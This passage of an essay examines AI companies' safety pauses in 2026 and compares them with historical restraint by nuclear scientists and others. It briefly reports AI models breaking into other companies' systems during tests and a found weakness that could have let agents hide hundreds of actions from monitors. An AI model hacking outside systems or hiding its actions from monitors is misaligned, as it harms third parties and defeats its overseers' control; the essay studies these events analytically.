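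OpenAI's rules require stronger safeguards before it can continue developing such a model, and much of the work on Astra was still suspended, according to AFP's *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* (2026). A threshold that OpenAI had set years earlier therefore helped hold the company back, although it was already rewriting the document that contained the threshold.

The pause set OpenAI back in other ways besides the two weeks of lost training. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported that the company acknowledged significant costs and delays from rebuilding its research systems. OpenAI also estimated that its new monitoring added 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models, according to the same article. Its president, Greg Brockman, said the company had stopped a quarter of its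 production engineering projects to free people for security work, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. OpenAI also kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning on hold, but it began training its much more powerful model on 28 August, so it did not stop scaling up for long.

Anthropic did not join in. Four days before OpenAI's announcement, it had published a 186-page risk report and said that it did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards described there. Both companies could have been right, since their models and safeguards differed. But Anthropic's models had also broken into other organisations' systems during tests. The company with the stronger reputation for caution was now the one that saw no need to pause, which Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* called a script flip.

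ANI's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning* reported Altman as saying that the whole field would have to agree on safety standards but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime". He may have had little choice. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have quit without a pause, and several senior safety staff had recently left. If Freedman is right, the threat of resignations did more to slow OpenAI than anything its rivals did.

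### The answers to Amodei's essay

Less than four weeks later, on 12 September, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. He wrote that AI's growing role in building its successors had sped up progress drastically since the summer, and that a group of AI agents more capable than OpenAI's but with similar faults could do catastrophic damage. He proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. He committed Anthropic to carrying out only the first of these proposals on its own.

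OpenAI had already been moving in this direction before Altman wrote "I agree with Dario" on the day of the essay. On 9 September its head of global affairs promised in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) that OpenAI would slow or stop systems it could not make safe enough. That same week Altman told staff that OpenAI could slow down alongside other laboratories, though some might not agree, according to CNA's *Altman tells staff OpenAI is open to slowing AI development*.

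Altman soon narrowed what he had agreed to. He said that pacing did not mean stopping, and that progress would stay rapid but be slower than it could be because safety checks take time and money. Hindustan Times' *Sam Altman reveals ‘two ways AI progress could go very badly’* reported that he thought this was worth it regardless of competitive pressure. He also said he would delay OpenAI's stock market listing until at least 2027 because of safety concerns. The delay could be expensive, though a company in the middle of a security overhaul might have had trouble listing anyway.

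Other executives committed to less. Musk's brief statement of agreement with Amodei, reported in AFP's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman say they agree with Anthropic CEO* (2026), did not commit xAI to anything. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, welcomed what he called a deliberate pace, as Exame's *Podemos perder o controle para a IA se corrida superar segurança* (2026) reported, and Microsoft published a code of conduct meant to keep humans in control of AI.

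Trump told reporters that the warnings were exaggerated and that "whoever wins AI, wins". The next day he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. House Speaker Mike Johnson also opposed a moratorium because of China, but said he would like the companies to take the lead in making AI safer.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, told the companies to slow down if their unreleased models frightened them, and to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission", according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). He added that their motives were not purely altruistic, since they would face enormous legal claims if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. Sacks was right that no law stopped a company from slowing down by itself, but Amodei and Altman had asked for help with rivals, including foreign ones,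 and they could not get that by acting alone.

The White House later shifted its position slightly, with the accord on superintelligence that several leading companies signed. During a Chinese state visit in September, the administration took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei applauded. A hotline could stop an accident from turning into a confrontation, but it does not slow AI development. No Chinese developer is known to have held back in response to the American statements.

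### Eleven days in September

OpenAI paused again on 20 September, this time stopping both reinforcement learning and its own staff's use of its most capable models. It used AI agents to search for ways out of its research systems, repaired the weaknesses they found and cut off internet access. It restarted on 1 October, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI also halted the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, on 28 September after its researchers raised safety concerns.

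The two pauses lasted 25 days in total, much less than the six-month moratorium that many researchers had called for in 2023. That was still a substantial delay for a company whose closest rivals were at most a few months behind or ahead. OpenAI used the time for work it could describe in detail, though outsiders could confirm only some of it. In a pilot review earlier in the year, the research groups METR and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from its monitors. OpenAI told the groups it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

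Google disclosed on 18 September, only after questions from the Wall Street Journal, that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems during a test in May. Meta had reported a similar case in August. Neither company is known to have stopped training as a result. The trade publication PYMNTS ran the headline *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* two weeks after Meta's report.

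### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pre-training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pre-training is the first and usually largest stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text and other data. Anthropic moved technical staff to safety and security, found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, and began building computing systems that would make its models harder to steal. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if the work had not gone well enough by January.

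According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he called six weeks substantial compared with the few months that usually separate American companies. Their lead over Chinese models is rarely more than six to twelve months. If Anthropic led its nearest rival by three months (13 weeks), the delay would use up 46 per cent of that lead, and if it led by two months, 69 per cent. A six-month lead over Chinese developers would shrink by 23 per cent. The delay looks larger still given METR's estimate that Anthropic has been progressing at 1.9 times its earlier rate, because six weeks at that rate are worth about 11 weeks at the old one.

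These figures are upper limits because Anthropic delayed only one stage of work on one model, and its researchers could keep improving existing models and preparing the next one. Anthropic may also recover some of the lost time if the new model trains more smoothly on more secure systems.

Anthropic also introduced a 14-day waiting period between training a model that advances the frontier and using it in research meant to make later models more capable. The wait is supposed to stop each generation from immediately speeding up work on the next. Amodei himself recommended 60 to 90 days. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* took the difference as a sign of pressure from investors. Amodei replied that even a limited wait keeps Anthropic from using a new model in this research immediately, and that the company may lengthen the wait.

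How long a company waits before using a new model for research matters a great deal if new models arrive quickly. If the company trains one every 90 days, a 14-day wait leaves each model 76 days to help with research before its successor arrives. A 60-day wait leaves 30 days, and a 90-day wait leaves none. Researchers can still use the previous model during the wait, so the loss of speed depends on how much better the new one is. A 14-day wait would probably slow Anthropic only slightly, and it would give the company two weeks to notice that something was wrong.

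Later the same day, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's call for shared standards, which also proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, with the limits adjusted over time. Lotz (2026) noted in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that both companies had acknowledged slowing down would put them at a competitive disadvantage. No rival is known to have matched Anthropic's delay in the days that followed.

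### Reasons to doubt the delay

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether Anthropic gave anything up by delaying pre-training. Only Anthropic knows when it would otherwise have begun, and a company that was waiting for chips or short of ideas could describe its delay in the same words. The count of security problems fixed also comes from Anthropic. METR has had staff inside the company since October and could in principle check the original schedule, which no outsider could have done for Claude in 2022. It is harder to check whether a delay made a company's models safer than whether the delay happened.

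Sceptics can also point out that Anthropic kept releasing new models throughout the autumn, including updates to its most capable lines, Mythos and Fable, as Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported. Amodei replies that Anthropic has now paused the general release of new frontier models and delayed the full use of one inside the company, and that these delays have been costly. Both accounts can be true, because a delay in pre-training costs little while customers are still buying the models Anthropic already has, but much more later if a rival's next model arrives first.

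The timing raises another doubt. Anthropic had raised a record $81 billion by listing its shares on 19 November. It announced the delay 11 days later, when a bad reaction could no longer reduce that sum. Its shares rose 15.9 per cent that day. One day's price is weak evidence about long-term costs, but investors plainly did not punish Anthropic, and some may have liked a company that looked careful. However, the shares had fallen below their offer price the week before, so it was an uncomfortable time to announce bad news. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Its decision not to release Claude in 2022 is good evidence for this, because Anthropic lost ground to ChatGPT and gained no publicity, having kept the decision private.

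January will be a harder test than November was. If Anthropic is unhappy with its progress and a rival has released a stronger model by then, extending the delay, as Amodei promised, would mean giving up far more than the first six weeks did.

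## Why has principled restraint been rare and partial?

Anthropic's six-week delay affected one stage of work on one model, and most restraint in a race has been similarly limited. Few competitors have given up a whole programme on principle. Part of the reason is how people come to think about the work they are doing. At Los Alamos, for example, many scientists who had joined only to deter Germany stayed after Germany was beaten.

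### Why Rotblat's colleagues stayed

Joseph Rotblat was not allowed to discuss his departure, but he learned from earlier and much later conversations why his colleagues stayed. The reason he heard most often was scientific curiosity. People wanted to see whether their calculations would hold, and thought the debate about using the bomb should wait until after the first test. Others wanted to wait until the war with Japan was over, because the bomb might save many American lives. Rotblat told the National Security Archive that news of Japan's cruelty to prisoners had also changed people's minds. Some agreed that the project should have stopped, but feared for their careers if they took a stand alone.

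Rotblat considered all these people a minority with a social conscience. He thought most scientists "were not bothered by moral scruples" and were content to let others decide how to use their work. As the one who left, he may have judged the rest harshly, though he admitted he might take part again in a similar situation.

Those who put off the debate left themselves little time for it, because the first atomic test took place on 16 July 1945, three weeks before the bombing of Hiroshima.

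### The meeting on the "gadget"

In early 1945, Robert Wilson, who had been a pacifist before the war, put up notices for a meeting about the impact of the "gadget", as the scientists called the bomb. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Robert R. Wilson’s Interview*, recorded in 1982, he recalled Robert Oppenheimer warning him that the meeting would get him into trouble with the security officers. Wilson held it anyway, and perhaps twenty people came and asked why they were still building a bomb when the war in Europe was nearly won.

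Oppenheimer came too and dominated the discussion. Delegates were about to meet in San Francisco to found the United Nations, and he suggested that they should know such a weapon was possible before they planned the peace. The scientists also suspected that the military would try to keep an undemonstrated bomb secret after the war. By the end, they agreed that they should build the bomb and demonstrate it.

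This gave people with doubts a moral reason to continue. That reason no longer applied after delegates signed the United Nations charter on 26 June, almost three weeks before the first test, but the work continued.

Lamperti recounts that Wilson later wrote that Germany's defeat never made him think of re-examining his own part in the work. Although Wilson had called the meeting, the group may have debated what the project should do without asking whether they themselves should leave it. Word and Silence's *Week of the Bomb Wednesday* (2019), a collection of quotations, includes Wilson's remark that leaving "simply was not in the air". The physicist Victor Weisskopf, who had attended the meeting, said that quitting did not even cross his mind.

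### Technically sweet

Oppenheimer gave an explanation at his security hearing in 1954. "When you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it," he said, and you argue about what to do with it only after you have succeeded. He said this was what happened with the atomic bomb.

In the hearing transcript published in *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (Polenberg, 2002), Oppenheimer explained his committee's advice against the hydrogen bomb. He said he could not imagine the committee writing in the same tone in 1949 if it had known about the design found by early 1951. He also said that its later reports on the hydrogen bomb never mentioned the moral issues again. By this account, the objection weakened as the weapon became feasible, when it mattered most. But Oppenheimer was defending himself against the charge that he had obstructed the bomb, so he had good reason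 to play down his opposition. He acknowledged that other members might disagree.

### Secrecy and divided work

Secrecy made it hard for people with doubts to find each other. Security officials threatened to arrest Rotblat if he told colleagues why he was leaving, according to The New York Review of Books. He had worked in Wilson's group, according to the CERN Courier, yet Wilson spent years wondering why nobody had left on principle. Wilson also visited the Chicago laboratory about once a month and heard scientists there discuss demonstrating the bomb, but he did not know they had made a formal proposal to the government. If several people at Los Alamos would have left together but not alone, not knowing each other's views could have kept them all there.

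General Groves also wanted each scientist to know only his own part of the project. Oppenheimer resisted and won a good deal of openness inside Los Alamos, so divided work probably explains less there than at later laboratories. The writer Debra Rosenthal interviewed staff at Sandia, a laboratory that engineers nuclear explosives into usable weapons. In a passage reproduced by the Los Alamos Study Group, a disarmament organisation, an older scientist said "We make weapons" but predicted that a newly hired 27-year-old would tell her he did research and had little to do with weapons.

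### Learning to see the work as ethical

In 1987 the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson moved to Livermore, California, to study the scientists at its nuclear weapons laboratory. He could not go past the cafeteria, so he lodged with employees, went to their churches, joined their sports teams and interviewed dozens of weapons scientists. In *Who Are Nuclear Weapons Scientists?*, he says he expected right-wing Republicans but met more liberals than conservatives, including some who had protested against the Vietnam War. About 70 per cent were active Christians. They had taken their jobs for the relaxed atmosphere, the teamwork and the equipment, and few had set out to design bombs.

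The nuclear weapons scientists Hugh Gusterson interviewed believed that their weapons prevented wars and would never be used. In an interview published by Guernica, he recalled one telling him that working on conventional weapons would be immoral, because armies actually use them. Hugh DeWitt, a physicist at Livermore, wrote in *At Peace With The Bomb* that most staff at the weapons laboratories thought deterrence was enough to justify their careers.

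Gusterson argued that life at the laboratory strengthened these beliefs. Security checks made scientists feel that they belonged to an elite and taught them to police themselves, for example by staying away from peace activists' meetings. Nuclear tests strengthened the beliefs even more, according to MIT Technology Review's *Inside the Bomb Factory* (1997), a review of his book *Nuclear Rites*. Each successful test reassured the designers that skilled people could control the weapons, and they extended this confidence to deterrence. They also used words that distanced them from death, calling a bomb a "device" and speaking of "collateral damage".

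Scientists still had private doubts. They repeatedly told Gusterson he was lucky to be talking to them because, unlike their colleagues, they thought about the ethics of their work. He realised that many of them did, but they had nowhere at the laboratory to discuss it together. Leaving was also hard, because secrecy could keep them from showing a new employer their past work. Gusterson said in MIT News' *Anthropologist explores weapons-science culture* that they had "mortgaged their careers" to national defence.

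Gusterson found many of his subjects through introductions from their colleagues, so he probably met fewer people who had left in disgust. His account also does not show that the scientists were wrong. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and deterrence may be part of the reason. The reviewer complained that Gusterson described how people acquired their beliefs but avoided judging those beliefs.

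One episode suggests that Livermore's interests as a laboratory shaped its staff's opinions. In the late 1980s Livermore insisted that it could not guarantee old weapons without testing, and only one insider, the weapons designer Ray Kidder, publicly disagreed. In 1993 the energy secretary invited Kidder and two other physicists to debate the laboratories' directors. One director then offered to keep the weapons reliable without tests if the laboratories received the same resources as before. *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works If You Can't Test It?*, by Gusterson for the Institute for Advanced Study, describes how Livermore built a staff consensus for the opposite position within a decade. Better simulations and generous funding both helped to justify the change.

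### How many people objected?

Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left Los Alamos on moral grounds. Wilson remembered "hundreds of scientists" there, and if there were between 200 and 900, Rotblat was 0.1 to 0.5 per cent of them. Seventy scientists in Chicago signed the petition to Truman, or 10 to 23 per cent of the laboratory's scientists if it had between 300 and 700 at the time. In the 1980s, 57 per cent of the faculty in America's top physics departments joined the boycott of missile defence money, but many of them may have given up nothing by joining.

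The share of scientists who object falls steeply as they have more to lose by objecting. The groups also differed in other ways. The professors of the 1980s could organise openly in peacetime, and the Chicago scientists had finished most of their work by 1945. But the figures give little support to Rotblat's view that most scientists had no scruples. Many more people object when they have little to lose and their colleagues are objecting too.

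These counts also leave out people who never joined. Isidor Rabi turned down the post of associate director at Los Alamos partly because he disliked bombing. He also thought radar was more urgent, and his wife did not want to move. His refusal was only partial, since he still visited and advised the project.

### What keeps people working at AI companies

Silence is a much weaker explanation for the lack of restraint at AI companies today. By the summer of 2026, more than a thousand employees of AI companies had publicly asked for tools to slow AI research, yet nearly all the work went on. Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, had noticed in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that people who feared AI could cause human extinction hardly discussed slowing it down. Grace suggested some reasons that resemble those Rotblat heard. Working out how to build a mind is fascinating, and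 obstructing other people's projects feels hostile. Some people also hoped that advanced AI would arrive in time to extend their lives.

Companies also attract people who already accept the case for building AI. Recruits who choose Anthropic for its responsible practices may worry about AI more than most people do, but people who think even a careful company should not build it probably don't apply. A company can therefore have many employees who worry about AI but few who would stop building it.

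Leaving a company is expensive for employees who have yet to receive some of their shares, but the shares they already own can help them leave by supporting them afterwards. Jacob Coxon, for example, gave up future Anthropic shares but kept his OpenAI ones. Owning shares also gives people a reason to believe that their company ought to win. One resignation is not enough to judge how strong these effects are.

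The evidence on investors is mixed. They may have pushed Anthropic to wait only 14 days, but its shares rose when it delayed training. Government pressure is easier to see in the dispute over military use of Anthropic's models and in President Trump's dismissal of calls for a slowdown.

The belief that rivals will go ahead probably matters most, because executives and employees mention it even when they ask to slow down. AI companies have better evidence about their rivals than the Manhattan Project had about Germany, since rivals regularly release products. But some people go further and treat the outcome as fixed. Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, published a post called "The future of AI is already written". Drago replied in *Technocalvinism* that people can still choose which technologies to develop first. Anyone who thinks the outcome is inevitable has no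 reason to check whether a rival is close or would slow down too.

### Is restraint as rare as it looks?

Rotblat agreed to cite family reasons for leaving Los Alamos and didn't publish his actual reasons until 1985. If he had died before then, historians might have concluded that nobody left on principle. Anyone else who left on principle but agreed to cite family reasons and never wrote a memoir is still uncounted.

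Unbuilt technologies are easy to miss for similar reasons. Suppose historians hear about 90 per cent of the cases in which someone went ahead with a dangerous technology, but only 20 per cent of those in which someone held back. If there were 100 cases of the first kind and 50 of the second, historians would know of 90 and 10. Restraint would seem to occur in a tenth of cases, when it really occurred in a third.

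The legal scholar Matthijs Maas collected neglected examples of abandoned technologies in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), including radioactive dust weapons, weather weapons, nuclear-powered aircraft and a 10-gigaton bomb proposed by Edward Teller. States also abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they started or considered. Maas argued that people later assume an abandoned technology could never have worked, even when someone gave it up because of its risks.

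Maas has listed about 160 candidate cases of restraint, many of which still need proper study. Some are doubtful, such as the decline of early electric cars, which he attributes to a preference for petrol cars as more masculine and better for touring, though poor batteries may explain it just as well. He found genuine concern about risks, treaties, reputation or public opinion in only a few cases. Others ended because of cost, political instability or quarrels between departments. His work therefore shows that restraint is more common than people think, but it provides less evidence of restraint on principle.

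Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group, looked for something closer to principle. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harms that would mainly fall on others. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives rough estimates for the three cases it has investigated:

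| Technology | Estimated value given up | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering to cool the planet | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups opposed experiments |
| Nuclear power in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Public opposition and political decisions |
| Deliberately infecting volunteers to test COVID-19 vaccines | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives | Ethics boards |

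These estimates weaken the claim that people always pursue a valuable technology. They also show that restraint can be a mistake, since restraint in the second and third cases may have led to many deaths. Ethics boards and regulators tend towards caution because people blame them for approving something harmful but seldom for blocking something useful.

AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* acknowledges that it is unclear who could have collected most of this money. A drug company, for example, could not have charged for every life an earlier vaccine saved. Norms can also collapse quickly. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering research, the number of papers rose more than twentyfold in two years.

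None of the three cases involved a competitor giving up a lead on principle while a rival continued. Most of the restraint came from regulators, ethics boards and public opposition, which could often restrain every competitor in a country at once. Restraint in general is therefore less rare than it looks, but it still seems rare for one competitor to hold back alone when doing so puts it at a disadvantage.

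In *The History, Epistemology and Strategy of Technological Restraint*, Maas wrote that he did not yet favour restraint as a strategy for AI, and that several conditions that had helped restraint in the past were weak or missing for AI. Developers often gave up technologies that needed many years of work and earned nothing along the way, or that a single institution controlled. AI companies sell each model while they build the next, so a company that stops loses income almost immediately, and its customers can switch to a rival.
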